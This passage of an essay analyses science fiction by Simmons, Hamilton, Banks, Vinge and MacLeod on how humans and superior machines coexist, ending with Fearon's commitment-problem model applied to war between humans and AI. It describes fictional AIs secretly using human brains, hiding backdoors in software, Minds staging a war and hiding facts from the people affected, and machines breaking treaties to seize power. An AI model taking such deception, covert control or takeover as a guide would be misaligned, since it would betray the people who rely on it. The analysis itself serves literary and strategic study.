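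Anyone else in transit presumably dies with him, and everyone else is stranded on whichever planet they are on. A family whose house had rooms on four worlds may now be separated. Renaissance Vector is heavily populated and has no farms. Ships still fly, but a trip that used to take one step now takes months or years. Riots break out across the old network, and Gladstone lets a mob kill her, partly as penance. The fatline, which carries messages faster than light, then goes dead as well, so people can't call other worlds for help.

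Palmer argues that people in novels like these can have pleasures and adventures but no political choice. Even Gladstone, who makes one of the largest decisions of any politician in fiction, can only choose between destroying the network and losing the war, because earlier governments built everything on the portals. Like the criminals who free Wintermute in *Neuromancer*, she also decides for billions of people without asking them, though they did elect her.

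### Buying what you can't inspect

The Hegemony does not understand the TechnoCore's portals and cannot manage without them, so it keeps using them until Gladstone destroys them. Milder remedies would otherwise have been possible. Engineers who understood the portals could have found out what they did to people's brains, and the government could then have demanded a change. A society that could manage without portals could have closed them as soon as it had doubts, and reopened them if the doubts proved unfounded.

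Reliable service makes this worse. Every year that the portals work, people trust them more and arrange more of their lives around them, which makes them harder to give up. But the portals would take a traveller to the right planet whether or not the Core was using her brain on the way, so she cannot learn from three centuries of reliable travel whether it was.

The dependence is mutual, because the Core lives in the portals and needs the brains of the people who pass through them. This could have supported a fair and fairly stable deal. The Hegemony might have agreed to keep the network running, and some citizens might have rented out their spare brainpower if the Core had asked and paid them. By hiding where it lived, the Core denied humans leverage, but it also kept them from using that leverage to negotiate. When Gladstone discovers in the middle of an invasion that she can destroy the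 Core's home, she does so within hours.

Perhaps the Core was right not to trust humans with its location. Any agreement would have faced the commitment problem, because each side would have had to believe that the other would keep its word after the balance of power changed. But secrecy protected the Core only while it lasted, and a cybrid the Core had built revealed the location.

### A planet in exchange for simpler software

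Peter F. Hamilton's *Pandora's Star* (2004) starts from a similar position and reaches a better settlement. People in his Commonwealth travel between planets by train through wormholes, which artificial intelligences once controlled. These machines became self-aware, didn't want to spend their existence managing a railway, and asked for a planet of their own. In return they supplied simpler programs, known as restricted intelligences, which could do the same work without becoming self-aware.

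Together the machines form the Sentient Intelligence, or SI. It governs itself on its own planet, so the settlement combines secession with partition. The SI still talks to humans, who bring it their problems, and it helps when it sees a reason to. It also recruits a human agent, Mellanie Rescorai, to investigate for it.

Hamilton's humans depend on the SI much less than the Hegemony depends on the Core, because they invented and still own the wormholes, and their trains would keep running if the SI cut off contact. The SI has also already delivered most of what it promised, so it can't threaten to withhold it, whereas the Core must keep providing its advice and portals.

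One weak point of the agreement is the software. A mind much cleverer than its customers could hide something in a program that their best engineers might never find. Simpler programs are easier to test than a conscious mind, but programs that are simple to the SI may not be simple to the engineers. To use them safely, the Commonwealth must be able to test them or trust the SI, and it mostly trusts the SI.

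When hostile aliens invade, the SI does less than many people hope. This is disappointing, but it is how independent neighbours behave, and the SI never promised to fight. The Commonwealth can be annoyed with it without destroying its own railways.

### Old gods, new gods and the end of evolution

Simmons takes the titles of the first two Hyperion novels from unfinished poems by Keats about the Titans, the old gods of Greek myth, and the Olympians who replace them. HiLobrow's *VURT YOUR ENTHUSIASM (8)* (2024) describes the poem "Hyperion" as about gods being replaced by their children and treats it as a metaphor for humans and the machines they made. The Kara.Reviews reviewer likewise casts the Hegemony as the Titans and the Core as the usurping Olympians, and thinks the comparison lifts the book above the usual story of machine rebellion.

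Palmer is less impressed by Simmons's many references to Keats, and argues that their effect is "not of pattern but of proliferation". Brawne Lamia, for instance, takes her first name from Keats's fiancée, Fanny Brawne, and her surname from a character in one of his poems, and Palmer can't see how anyone could combine the two. He is right about the names, but the displaced gods matter more to the plot than he allows. In Keats's "Hyperion", the sea god Oceanus tells the other Titans to accept defeat, since they once replaced older powers and something more beautiful has now replaced them. The Core is in the same position, because it hopes to outlast the humans who made it but is also building the god that will displace it. The Ultimates more or less agree with Oceanus, while the other factions want to survive.

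Simmons also draws on Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who believed that consciousness was evolving towards a final divine unity, the Omega Point. In *AIPolitics 17.5*, Saunders interprets the Core's project as an attempt to reach the Omega Point by computation, and thinks Simmons presents artificial minds as a continuation of human consciousness instead of a rival to it. The conference abstract *Evolving Humanity and Mystical Empathy in Dan Simmons’s Hyperion Cantos* (2025) connects Teilhard with the idea that humans could exceed their limits partly by converging with artificial intelligence.

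Teilhard's expectation that everything would converge on a single Omega Point doesn't fit the first two novels very well. They have two such gods at the end of time, one evolved from machines and one from humanity, and the two are at war. In Webb's account, the human god has three parts, Intellect, Empathy and the Void Which Binds (a level of reality beneath ordinary space), and Empathy has fled into the past to escape the fighting. The machines try to lure it out with the Shrike, a creature made of blades that impales people on a metal tree so that Empathy will feel their pain. The Stables design the Keats cybrids as bodies to trap Empathy in, but the cybrids side with humanity.

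### What the sequels take back

In Webb's account, humans destroy the Core and its portals at the end of *The Fall of Hyperion*. *Endymion* (1996) and *The Rise of Endymion* (1997) take place almost three centuries later and reveal that the Core survived. SF Encyclopedia says that the earlier story now looks like "a shell game" and the destruction of the portal network like a gimmick. Simmons also revises the history of Old Earth, which, as Palmer notes, was hidden rather than destroyed. The sequels credit its rescue to powers other than the Core.

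Severn correctly told Gladstone where the Core lived, but the Core moved elsewhere. It now provides services to the Catholic Church, which has become the strongest government in human space. Believers wear the cruciform, a cross-shaped parasite that grows into the body and brings its host back from the dead. Saunders explains that the cruciform alone damages the mind a little more with each resurrection. The Core has taught the Church how to prevent this damage. It has also supplied a starship drive that crosses any distance almost instantly but kills everyone on board, so only passengers who expect to be resurrected would accept it.

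The Core is again secretly using human brains, this time through the cruciforms, where it now lives. In one respect the new bargain is worse than the old one, because a traveller could avoid the portals by staying at home, but a believer carries the parasite everywhere and becomes mortal again by giving it up. Most people also know less about the Core than they might, because the Church has banned the epic poem that tells the story of Hyperion.

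Aenea, the daughter of Lamia and the first Keats cybrid, offers a way out. People who drink wine mixed with a little of her blood lose the cruciform and begin to sense the Void Which Binds for themselves. The Church captures her and puts her to death, but by then her followers have carried the blood to many worlds. Unlike Gladstone's order, her remedy doesn't have to take effect everywhere at once. Each person can decide whether to drink, and those who do will eventually die, as people did before the Core offered them the cruciform.

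## Leaving the shared world altogether, or choosing to stay: Banks and Vinge

The TechnoCore survived Gladstone's attack and went on living among humans in secret. Machines that transcend, by contrast, actually leave for a form of existence that humans cannot enter, at least while they remain human.

A machine that withdraws may still be physically present, unlike one that transcends, but people can easily mistake the first for the second because both fall silent. After Golem's last lecture, as long as its hardware stood at MIT, people could still guard it, read its power dial or, like the Hussites, try to blow it up. A transcended mind leaves them nothing to guard or attack, and nobody to plead with.

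Iain M. Banks and Vernor Vinge worked out this kind of departure more fully than anyone else in the period. An encyclopedia entry quoted on The Culture Wiki, a fan-written guide to Banks's novels, treats "sublime" in Banks as the equivalent of "transcend" in Vinge. But Vinge's minds move to another part of the galaxy, while Banks's leave ordinary space altogether. In Banks's fiction, everyone else depends for safety mainly on the kindness of machines that could have left but didn't, while in Vinge's a law of nature protects them.

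### How to Sublime

Banks set ten books in and around the Culture, a civilisation of some thirty trillion people that has no money and hardly any laws. Most of its people live on Orbitals, artificial rings about three million kilometres across. The Minds, artificial intelligences far more capable than humans, run the Orbitals and the larger ships.

A civilisation as advanced as the Culture can normally Sublime, or move into a realm folded up in dimensions people can't perceive. Banks mentioned the Sublimed in the first of the novels, *Consider Phlebas* (1987), but explained them properly only in the last, *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, Norman's doctoral thesis on the series, quotes him admitting that he began to think hard about Subliming because readers kept asking about it. The detailed rules are therefore partly an afterthought, and the books of 1996 and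 2000 may not assume all of them.

Under those rules a Mind can go alone, whenever it likes, and still be itself, but a single human can't. According to The Culture Wiki, anything as small as one person loses its separate existence in the Sublime unless it has a whole society around it. Biological species therefore go within the same hour, since those who went first would otherwise be too far gone for the rest to join them. An object called a Presence appears when a civilisation truly wants to leave, and each person says "I sublime" three times in front of it.

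So a Mind can leave its humans on any afternoon it chooses, but a human who wants to follow has to persuade everyone else.

The spoken words are supposed to ensure that nobody goes unwillingly. *The Hydrogen Sonata* shows how weak this safeguard may be. A people called the Gzilt have voted to Sublime when a ship arrives with a confession on behalf of a species that Sublimed long before. The holy book that taught the Gzilt they were special was one of that species' experiments. A Gzilt politician has the ship destroyed so that the news won't upset the plan. Several Culture Minds find out anyway, talk it over, and keep quiet too. The Gzilt who then say the words are willing but badly informed. Those who would rather stay may do so, but they lose nearly everyone they know within an hour.

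### Why almost nobody comes back

A Sublimed being that returns has to leave most of its enlarged mind behind, so it can't explain where it has been. One such being in *The Hydrogen Sonata* is the Zoologist, a Mind that lives as a guest aboard another ship and gives no useful answers when its host asks about the Sublime.

Others promised before they left that they would come back and report, but didn't. The usual explanation in the novels is that the Sublime is so wonderful that people forget about everything else. A character in *The Hydrogen Sonata* remarks that nobody has ever returned to say it was horrible. This is poor evidence that the Sublime is good, because anyone destroyed on arrival couldn't come back to say so, and those who do return can't describe what they saw. The broken promises suggest that a promise made before Subliming doesn't bind the mind that emerges from it, even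 if it was made sincerely.

Those who leave also abandon a good deal of property. In *The Hydrogen Sonata*, two less advanced species compete for the right to scavenge what the Gzilt will leave behind. Some individuals stay behind as a Remnant and keep in touch with those who went, which makes them the closest thing the Sublimed have to an embassy. A Remnant ship carried the confession to the Gzilt.

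Not all the Sublimed lose interest in the living. The Dra'Azon of *Consider Phlebas* maintain "Planets of the Dead", worlds whose inhabitants wiped themselves out, and let almost nobody land there. This is odd but does little harm. The Sublimed Chelgrians of *Look to Windward* are much worse. Only part of their species Sublimed, and that part built a heaven based on the old Chelgrian religion and admits the recorded minds of the dead to it.

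The plot of that novel depends on whom the Sublimed Chelgrians admit to their heaven. The Culture had tried to reform the Chelgrians' caste system by fixing an election, and set off a civil war that killed five billion. The review *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013) recounts that the Sublimed Chelgrians bar the war dead from heaven until an equal number of Culture citizens have died. Quilan, a bereaved soldier, therefore travels to the Orbital Masaq' to destroy the Mind that runs it, which would kill about a tenth of the inhabitants.

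The Chelgrians who Sublimed to a higher plane took their grudges and their caste system with them, and they now have a power over the living that no ordinary government could match. They are biological, but their example also undermines the comforting idea that machines that leave would be safe because they would stop caring what happens to those left behind.

### The machine that always leaves

In *Look to Windward*, Banks explains that artificial intelligences usually reflect the habits and assumptions of the people who built them, however much cleverer they become. Some builders have tried to produce a "perfect AI" with no cultural baggage, and such an AI always Sublimes at once. Most civilisations are unbothered by this, but the Culture finds it "almost a personal insult".

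If this is right, intelligence alone gives a mind no reason to stay with the people who made it, and somebody has to supply one. Norman draws that conclusion about the Minds, which he says the Culture makes imperfect on purpose, because perfect ones would be gone. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A mind with no inherited bias leaves as soon as it can.
2. The Culture's Minds are able to leave, and most of them don't.
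3. They must therefore have a bias towards staying, which their makers gave them.

The first step is doubtful, because a machine with no preferences would have no more reason to Sublime than to stay. The perfect AI evidently wants something, perhaps to understand more or to escape its limits, and Banks never explains why that want doesn't count as baggage. Lem's Golem raises the same problem, since it discarded loyalty but kept its curiosity.

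The argument also doesn't prove that anyone has to build in a fondness for humans. A bias towards the material world would be enough to keep a Mind out of the Sublime, and a Mind with that bias could still stay far away from people.

### Why the Minds stay with people

In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, an essay his friend Ken MacLeod posted online for him, Banks (1994) grants that real artificial intelligences might refuse to have anything to do with their makers. But he thinks it quite possible that they would agree to help the civilisation they came from, and he adds that builders might be able to design the software with this in mind.

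The essay lists what the Culture's designers, themselves machines for nearly all of the Culture's history, put into a new intelligence. It should want to live, to experience and to understand, and should enjoy its own thinking. The list doesn't mention people. Banks relies instead on the galaxy being endlessly interesting. He argues that a machine that filled the universe with copies of itself would seem mad to a real intelligence and, worse, boring, because there would be nothing left to find out.

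That is a decent argument against conquest but a weaker one against leaving. Curiosity might keep a Mind exploring star systems for a few thousand years, but in the later novels the Sublime offers unlimited room to grow, and a curious mind ought to want to see it. *Excession* describes a middle course, in which Minds simulate entire universes in their own heads and call it Infinite Fun. Some enjoy it so much that they withdraw their attention from the real universe, though their ships remain in it.

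The Culture's beliefs about the Sublime offer a better explanation. In *Excession*, as Norman quotes it, ideas such as good, fairness and justice stop mattering to anyone who goes there. The Culture could have Sublimed as much as eight thousand years earlier, but declined. A Mind that cares about justice has a reason not to become something that doesn't, just as a parent would refuse a pill that promised bliss but would end their interest in their children. This explains how a built-in attachment could survive in a mind capable of revising it, which Golem's builders never achieved with patriotism.

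The attachment also has to be easy for the Minds to maintain. Machines too simple to be conscious do the dull jobs, and running an Orbital takes only part of a Mind's attention. The Mind that runs Masaq' can talk separately to every inhabitant through millions of humanlike bodies. Humans are not needed to run the ships, and Banks puts their status aboard "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". The comparison with pets suggests that the attachment can last for many years without a contract.

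Norman compares the Minds with the willing slave, a stock figure of science fiction, but thinks their willingness is real because they may also refuse. Moravec's contented robots had no such choice. The freedom to refuse would mean less if the Culture's designers had removed every wish to use it, but one of the lesser machines, a drone, spends centuries in a desert making sand sculptures, which suggests that they hadn't. The Culture's tolerance does have limits. According to Banks, a machine with serious personality problems has to choose between redesign, a smaller role, and exile under supervision.

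In a public conversation that Norman quotes, Banks gave a shorter defence, that nobody can exploit machines because they can't suffer. His own novel contradicts this. The Mind of Masaq' fought in the Culture's war against the Idirans eight hundred years before, where it lost its twin and did things it can't forget. It sees Quilan's attack coming and stops it easily. Then, having made sure that its death will harm no human, it ends its own life as the light of a star destroyed in that war reaches the Orbital. Quilan, who also wants to die, dies with it.

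The review treats this as a harm that comes with the Culture's good works. The citizens want their society to improve others and soon get over the failures, while the Minds that do the work remember all of it. The same attachment that makes Masaq' a safe place to live has made its Mind miserable for centuries. A perfect AI would have felt neither the attachment nor the misery, and would not have been there to stop Quilan.

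### Ships that go their own way

A Mind that doesn't want to look after humans has many options less drastic than leaving for the Sublime. When the Culture voted on whether to fight the Idirans, some ships and habitats declared themselves neutral and became the Peace faction. Many never fully rejoined. Banks mentions millions of such ships, so parting from the Culture is common, and it is usually polite.

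*Excession* is mostly about such machines. Fetlińska, in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, treats them as its real protagonists, and quotes the critic David Pattie's remark that they play out the main plot over the humans' heads. An object older than the universe has appeared in space, and the Minds argue about how to respond, in long exchanges of messages that hardly any human sees.

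The ship *Sleeper Service* has been what the Culture calls an Eccentric for forty years. It carries people in suspended animation and arranges them into scenes from famous battles. Other Minds regard it as a bit of an embarrassment and send a ship to follow it around. Then it races off towards the object and reveals that it has secretly filled itself with warships. Its retirement was partly a cover, arranged with the Culture's intelligence service, and almost everyone, human and machine, had wrongly believed that it had left.

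The *Grey Area* is less popular. It reads people's minds without permission, mainly to find out who was responsible for massacres, and this breaks the Minds' strictest taboo. The other Minds shun it and call it by an obscene nickname. This hurts the ship, which would like company, but it keeps reading minds.

A secret group of Minds does something far more dangerous by tricking a cruel species called the Affront into seizing a store of Culture warships and starting a war. This is meant to give the Culture an excuse to defeat and reform the Affront. The plotters have stayed, and they mean well by their own standards, but they arrange the war without telling the thirty trillion people who might have to fight it.

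Banks also mocks the people who want to leave. In the same novel, the diplomat Genar-Hofoen meets a believer in universal Subliming and asks whether she thinks everybody should disappear up their own arses. She assures him, in all seriousness, that Subliming takes one away from such bodily concerns.

### Vinge's zones

Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) came out a year before the essay in which he predicted superhuman machines. In the novel, the galaxy limits how well anything can think, and the limit rises with distance from the centre.

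| Zone | Where it is | What can think there | Fastest travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | Around the galactic core | Hardly anything | Slower than light |
| Slow Zone | Further out, including Earth | People, but no machine cleverer than they are | Slower than light |
| Beyond | The outer galaxy | People and much better machines, improving towards the top | Faster than light |
| Transcend | The rim and outside it | Powers, which are superintelligences | Faster than light |

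The limits apply to hardware wherever it was built. A ship's computers get stupider as it travels down from the high Beyond, and if it drifts into the Slow Zone, its main drive stops working and the crew may be centuries from the nearest port. A Power that moved its whole mind there would lose nearly everything that made it a Power.

The border of the Slow Zone is much stronger than the ones in the partition stories. Rucker's boppers could enter the human dome on the Moon if they brought a refrigerator, and they were just as clever inside. A Power's mind can't run in the Slow Zone, whatever equipment it brings. People on Earth therefore don't need to make a treaty with a Power or guess whether it likes them.

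The people of the Beyond live closer to the Powers and know more about them. A person or a whole civilisation can move into the Transcend and remake itself as a Power. It may go on trading with its old neighbours and answering their questions for some years, but it usually falls silent within a decade. Those who study the Powers, and who call their subject applied theology, can't tell whether a silent one has died, risen higher or grown bored, just as Mannie couldn't tell what had happened to the computer on the Moon.

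While a Power's interest lasts, it can be unpleasant to receive. A Power called the Old One pays for the use of Relay, a great communications station in the Beyond. It also assembles a man, Pham Nuwen, from human remains salvaged from a wreck, and sends him to look around on its behalf without asking whether he wants the job. Pham can't tell which of his memories belonged to a real person and which the Old One made up. Ravna Bergsndot, a human librarian at Relay, falls in love with him anyway.

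### A Power that turns back

The book opens with a group of humans at the bottom edge of the Transcend, exploring an ancient archive that they hope will make them rich. They follow its instructions, which are more like bait, and wake something that has lain there for billions of years. It kills or takes over nearly all of them. A single ship escapes with sleeping children and, hidden on board, whatever once defeated the thing in the archive.

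The people of the Beyond call the newcomer the Blight. Ordinary Powers lose interest in lesser minds, but the Blight wants to own them. It spreads through the upper Beyond, where it can still think quite well, and takes direct control of whole populations. It also murders the Old One, which puts part of itself into Pham's head as it dies. Relay falls soon afterwards, and Ravna and Pham escape and fly downwards to find the missing ship.

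Physics helps them, because the nearer they get to the Slow Zone, the less cleverly the Blight can act, and it has to rely on fleets and agents. But it prepared some of those agents long ago. Two of Ravna's crew are Skroderiders, plant-like creatures that ride wheeled machines and depend on them for short-term memory. The Blight made the machines and gave them to the species in the distant past, and it can use them to take control of the riders. Everyone had supposed the gift was a kindness. An object from the Transcend can be useful and seem harmless for longer than any civilisation lasts, and still be under its maker's control.

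Pham reaches the weapon carried by the children's ship, and it moves the boundary. The Slow Zone surges outwards across thousands of light years, engulfing a large part of the Beyond along with the Blight, which can't survive there. Civilisations that depended on fast ships and clever machines suddenly lose both, and many of their people presumably die. Like Gladstone, Pham decides this for worlds that have never heard of him, and he doesn't survive it either.

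### Kindness or physics

Vinge's boundary has one great advantage over Banks's goodwill: it also protects people from hostile intelligences. Any Power, hostile or friendly, is helpless in the Slow Zone. The Minds' kindness keeps the Minds from harming people, but it was no use against the Sublimed Chelgrians, who felt no such kindness, until the Mind of Masaq' intervened.

People in the Slow Zone have that safety, but they go without anything a cleverer mind could do for them, including fast ships and machines that could cure what their own doctors can't. Those who want such things have to live higher up, and the best of them come from close to the Transcend, where the humans of the archive were digging. The Culture's citizens get these benefits where they already live, as long as the Minds remain fond of them.

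That fondness could lapse over time, because each generation of Minds designs the next, sometimes, as Banks writes in *Look to Windward*, without their makers' knowledge. If each generation cared slightly less about humans, the humans couldn't measure the change. They might learn of it only when Minds began to go, which each can do alone and whenever it chooses. The people left on an Orbital couldn't follow one by one, and they have let machines run everything for thousands of years. The Mind of Masaq' took care of its people before it died because it was still fond of them, but nothing obliges a Mind that has stopped caring to do the same.

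The online essay *the culture novels as a dystopia* raises almost the opposite worry, that the fondness can't change. It argues that the Minds present at the founding locked in their own values and maintain them by strength and surveillance, and that refusing to Sublime has left the Culture stuck. The lock-in claim is reasonable, since a civilisation that must build attachment into every Mind has to copy it from somewhere. But calling the result stagnation assumes that the Sublime is the proper next step, which the Culture denies. The existence of the Peace faction and the Eccentrics also suggests that the copying is fairly loose. Loose copying is more worrying for the humans than exact copying would be. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* describes the Minds as governing the worlds where the citizens live, and people with so little power are better off if the values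 of those who govern them don't change.

Vinge's protection is unreliable because the boundary moves. It drifts a little naturally, but Pham used something from the archive to push it outwards by thousands of light years, which saved people from the Blight. A mind that could pull it inwards would expose the safest places in the galaxy to attack, and their inhabitants would have no defence because they had never needed one. Vinge doesn't settle whether the zones are natural or were built by an older intelligence for its own reasons.

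Ravna has to live with that doubt in the sequel, *The Children of the Sky* (2011), where she is bringing up the rescued children on a planet that now lies in the Slow Zone. The remnants of the Blight's fleet are about thirty light years away, approaching at less than the speed of light. She keeps an instrument running to warn her if the boundary shifts again.

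## Whether terms can hold when one side keeps growing stronger

Ravna's instrument can only warn her, but the humans in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) can destroy the minds they fear, and they have to decide whether to do it while they still can.

Those minds were once people, a group called the Outwarders who copied themselves into computers at Jupiter some two centuries before the story and began to think and evolve at enormous speed. According to Allbery's *The Cassini Division, by Ken MacLeod* (2023), they took apart the moon Ganymede, built a wormhole, and broadcast viruses that shut down nearly every computer on Earth, which was already suffering from plagues and religious conflict. They also copied other people's minds by force and, according to Kara.Reviews' *The Cassini Division*, made the copies work on the wormhole. The fast folk, as humans call them, then declined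 into a sort of senility.

Humanity recovered and formed the Solar Union, a socialist society of thirty billion people without money. Its armed force, the Cassini Division, watches Jupiter from the moon Callisto and destroys anything that rises out of the planet's atmosphere. The viruses still arrive by radio, so the Union uses mechanical and chemical computers that they can't infect. Nobody agreed to this partition, and humans can maintain it because their neighbours on Jupiter have been barely awake.

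When the story begins, the fast folk are conscious again. They send friendly messages, but Markus's review, *The Cassini Division*, notes that the virus attacks continue. More of their kind are stored at the far end of the wormhole, on a capitalist planet called New Mars, where somebody might switch them on. The Division has prepared a surprise attack, and Publishers Weekly's *The Cassini Division* lists comets among its weapons. The Union could also seek a treaty. Ellen May Ngwethu, one of the Division's senior officers, wants to use the comets. Danny Reviews' *The Cassini Division* (2003) recounts that she loses the debate, and the Union tries talking first.

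### Why Ellen wants to strike first

Ellen believes in the "true knowledge", a philosophy that bonded labourers put together in a camp whose library held only Marx, Darwin, Nietzsche and a few of their contemporaries. Shalizi (2015) quotes its main claims in *The free development of each is the condition of the war*: living things survive by using up matter and, if necessary, other living things; people are free to do whatever is in their power; and they should work with those who share their interests and fight those who don't. The Union's citizens have built a generous and comfortable society on these principles because they think cooperation benefits them.

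Her case against a treaty comes to something like this:

1. A promise restrains the fast folk only while breaking it would cost them more than they would gain.
2. Humans can impose that cost today, because the comets would kill them.
3. The fast folk improve much faster than humans do, so before long the comets won't frighten them.
4. After that, no promise they have made will restrain them.
5. Humans should therefore destroy them now.

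Her other reasons don't support the argument. She thinks an uploaded mind is a "flatline", a simulation without consciousness, so killing a planet full of them is no worse than wiping a disk. She also wants revenge because she fears her parents were among the people the Outwarders put to work.

### The case against her

In MacLeod's novel, the best replies come from Mary-Lou Smith, a delegate of the Union's council who also believes in the true knowledge. She asks why more powerful and intelligent beings should be worse than humans rather than better. Ellen can only answer, "Because good means good for us!" Smith then asks who "us" is. She regards humans and post-humans as machines with minds in a mindless universe, and thinks that any of them who can work together belong on the same side. She thinks Ellen has spent two centuries fighting and has mistaken half of the philosophy for the whole.

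Shalizi thinks Ellen comes off much worse in this exchange unless she really can destroy the fast folk. That condition matters because, under the true knowledge, the weak can only find allies or submit. If the comets missed, Ellen would have to make friends with Jupiter as quickly as possible to follow her own principles.

The novel also has a second version of the true knowledge, in which power needn't mean the ability to hurt anyone. Babies have power over adults because adults value them and don't want to stop. Humans might have the same power over the fast folk, who descend from them. But unlike the people in whom parental love evolved, the fast folk can edit their own brains.

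The Division itself is a better counterexample to the claim that only power restrains anyone. It has the ships and the bombs, and the peaceful majority of the Union could hardly resist a takeover. Yet the Division doesn't seize power, and its members risk their lives for people who disagree with them. In an essay for Washington Monthly, the political scientist Henry Farrell calls them part-time altruists and says that the Union works only because its enforcers hold back. Ellen's theory can't explain her own conduct, so she shouldn't be so sure that it explains everyone else's.

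MacLeod does not write as her supporter either. Fantasy Literature's *The Cassini Division by Ken MacLeod* points out that he makes fun of her several times, once at the climax. In *Response*, MacLeod (2015) says he got the true knowledge partly from a speech in Robert Heinlein's *Starship Troopers* in which a teacher calls voting a form of force. MacLeod concluded that poorer people should use that force in their own interest, and his practical aim was to justify a rather moderate social democracy.

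### What the fast folk do

Ellen's prediction turns out to be right. Farrell writes that the fast folk cheat as soon as they get the chance and try to absorb every mind they can reach. The comets hit Jupiter, and the humans survive. In *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, Shalizi (1999) couldn't decide whether this made her the saviour of humanity, the biggest mass-murderer in history, or both. Kara.Reviews complains that the ending is rushed and that Ellen is conveniently right about everything.

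She is right about the attack, but not necessarily about the reasons for it. The attack doesn't show that the fast folk lacked consciousness or that machine minds must be hostile. Farrell offers two better explanations that don't depend on what the fast folk are made of: they don't expect to be around for the punishment, and they are about to become too strong to punish.

Shalizi's example of two bandits illustrates the first explanation. If Alice and Babur rob caravans together, each gets $1,000 per raid. If one betrays the other, the traitor gets $2,000 and the victim loses $500. If both betray each other, neither gets anything. Suppose each will cooperate until the other betrays them, and never again afterwards. Betrayal then brings $2,000 once, while cooperation brings $1,000 per raid for as long as the raids continue. If the chance of another raid is always one half, cooperation is also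 worth $2,000 on average (1,000 + 500 + 250 and so on), so betrayal is worth more if the chance is any smaller.

The fast folk die or turn into somebody else within a short time by human standards, so retaliation that takes a year to arrive would fall on their remote descendants. Any who agreed to a treaty would also soon be replaced by others who had not.

The machines' growing strength would still be a problem even if they lived for ever. Farrell links this problem to a standard explanation of why rational states go to war.

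### Fearon's puzzle

In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why two sensible governments would ever fight. War is destructive, so both would do better to divide what is at stake roughly as a war would be likely to. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* summarises the paper with the example of a state that has an 80 per cent chance of winning and so should get about 80 per cent of what is at stake.

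Suppose the prize is worth 1, the first side would win a war with probability *p*, and war does each side damage worth *c*. War is then worth *p* − *c* to the first side and 1 − *p* − *c* to the other. Any peaceful division that gives the first side between *p* − *c* and *p* + *c* is at least as good as war for both. Such a division exists as long as *c* is greater than zero.

Fearon found two main reasons why states may fail to agree on a division that suits them both. The first is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and an incentive to exaggerate them. The second is the commitment problem, in which the sides know of such a division but can't trust each other to keep to it. Nobody enforces agreements between states, so a state that will be much stronger in ten years can't credibly promise today that it won't ask for more then. Its weaker neighbour may therefore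 prefer to fight now. This can happen even if neither side is greedy or mistaken, and even if the rising state sincerely wishes it could bind itself.

### An illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Humans and machines both want something worth 1 in each of two periods, such as the use of a territory for this decade and the next. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and a war in the first period settles who gets the territory in both. Humans have a 0.7 chance of winning a war in the first period, but only a 0.2 chance in the second.

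If humans fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. Under a peace, the machines can give them at most the whole prize in the first period, worth 1. In the second period, humans could get only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 by fighting, so the machines need offer them no more than that. The best peace that humans can believe in is therefore worth 1.1, which is less than 1.3, so they fight.

| What happens | First period | Second period | Total for humans |
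|---|---|---|---|
| Humans fight now with a 0.7 chance | Settled by the war | Settled by the war | 1.3 |
| Humans fight now with a 0.55 chance | Settled by the war | Settled by the war | 1.0 |
| Both stay and keep the peace | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| The machines leave and drop their claim | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The machines leave and come back for it | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The war is wasteful because humans expect 1.3 from it and machines 0.5, a total of 1.8 when there was 2 to share. Both sides would prefer a settlement that gave humans 1.4 and machines 0.6. But humans would have to receive 0.4 of their 1.4 in the second period, when the machines would need to offer only 0.1.

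If humans start with a 0.55 chance of winning, fighting is worth only 1.0, so they settle even though they know the terms will get worse. They have less to lose by waiting than they would if they started stronger. Under these assumptions, humans fight only if their starting chance is above 0.6, so the most dangerous side is one that is comfortably ahead but about to fall behind.

Raising the losses from war doesn't necessarily prevent it. If each side lost 0.2 by fighting, war now would be worth 1.2 to the humans. But they would have nothing to gain by fighting in the second period, so the machines would not need to offer them anything then, and peace would be worth only 1.0. The humans would still fight. This result depends on the machines making the last offer. If the humans could hold out for the most that the machines would concede to avoid a war, then with the original, lower losses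 they would keep 0.3 in the second period, and peace would be worth as much as fighting.

In this example, humans keep 2 if the machines leave and really drop their claim, which is far more than they could win. If there is a chance *r* that the machines return in the second period, letting them go is worth 2 − 0.9*r*, which is better than fighting unless *r* is above about 78 per cent. This high threshold depends on counting defeat as the loss of one more share of the prize. People who expect to die if the machines return would count defeat as a greater loss and accept less risk.

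The machines' departure is also credible only if the new place is worth more to them than the 0.9 they could have had in the second period by staying, or if they never wanted the prize. The fast folk already had the largest planet in the solar system to themselves but still came out.

### Machines as the rising side

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to machines that have roughly human powers and goals that conflict with ours, and that can plan around what others will do. These machines wouldn't need a state of their own to fight a government. He imagines them organising strikes, pooling money in cryptocurrency and paying for their own police, and he thinks mistreated machines in a weak country could revolt before any war between governments. He expects three causes of war to be unusually strong.

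Information failures arise because it is hard to know what a machine can do or how it reasons. In *The Cassini Division*, for example, the Division plans to attack an enemy whose goals it can't understand, as Glenn (2020) describes in *Diamond Age 75 (53)*. A friendly message from Jupiter could come from a friend or from an enemy playing for time, and Ellen can't tell which.

Shifts in power create what Fearon calls a commitment problem. A machine's abilities grow as it gets more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and it might also improve itself. Goldstein proposes capping that growth. In the illustration, a cap that kept the humans' later chance of winning at 0.4 instead of 0.2 would raise the value of peace to 1.3, and humans would no longer have a reason to fight. The Cassini Division limits where the fast folk can go, but not how clever they become at home, which is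 the growth Goldstein wants to cap.

Goldstein's remaining cause is a lack of focal points, the obvious lines that enemies often respect to limit a war, such as stopping at a river or sparing each other's cities and prisoners. These limits work because both sides have cities and can lose soldiers. Machines may have no civilians, cities or territory, so neither side would know what restraint to expect from the other. Gladstone faced such an enemy when she destroyed the portals, because the Core's home was also everybody's transport system.

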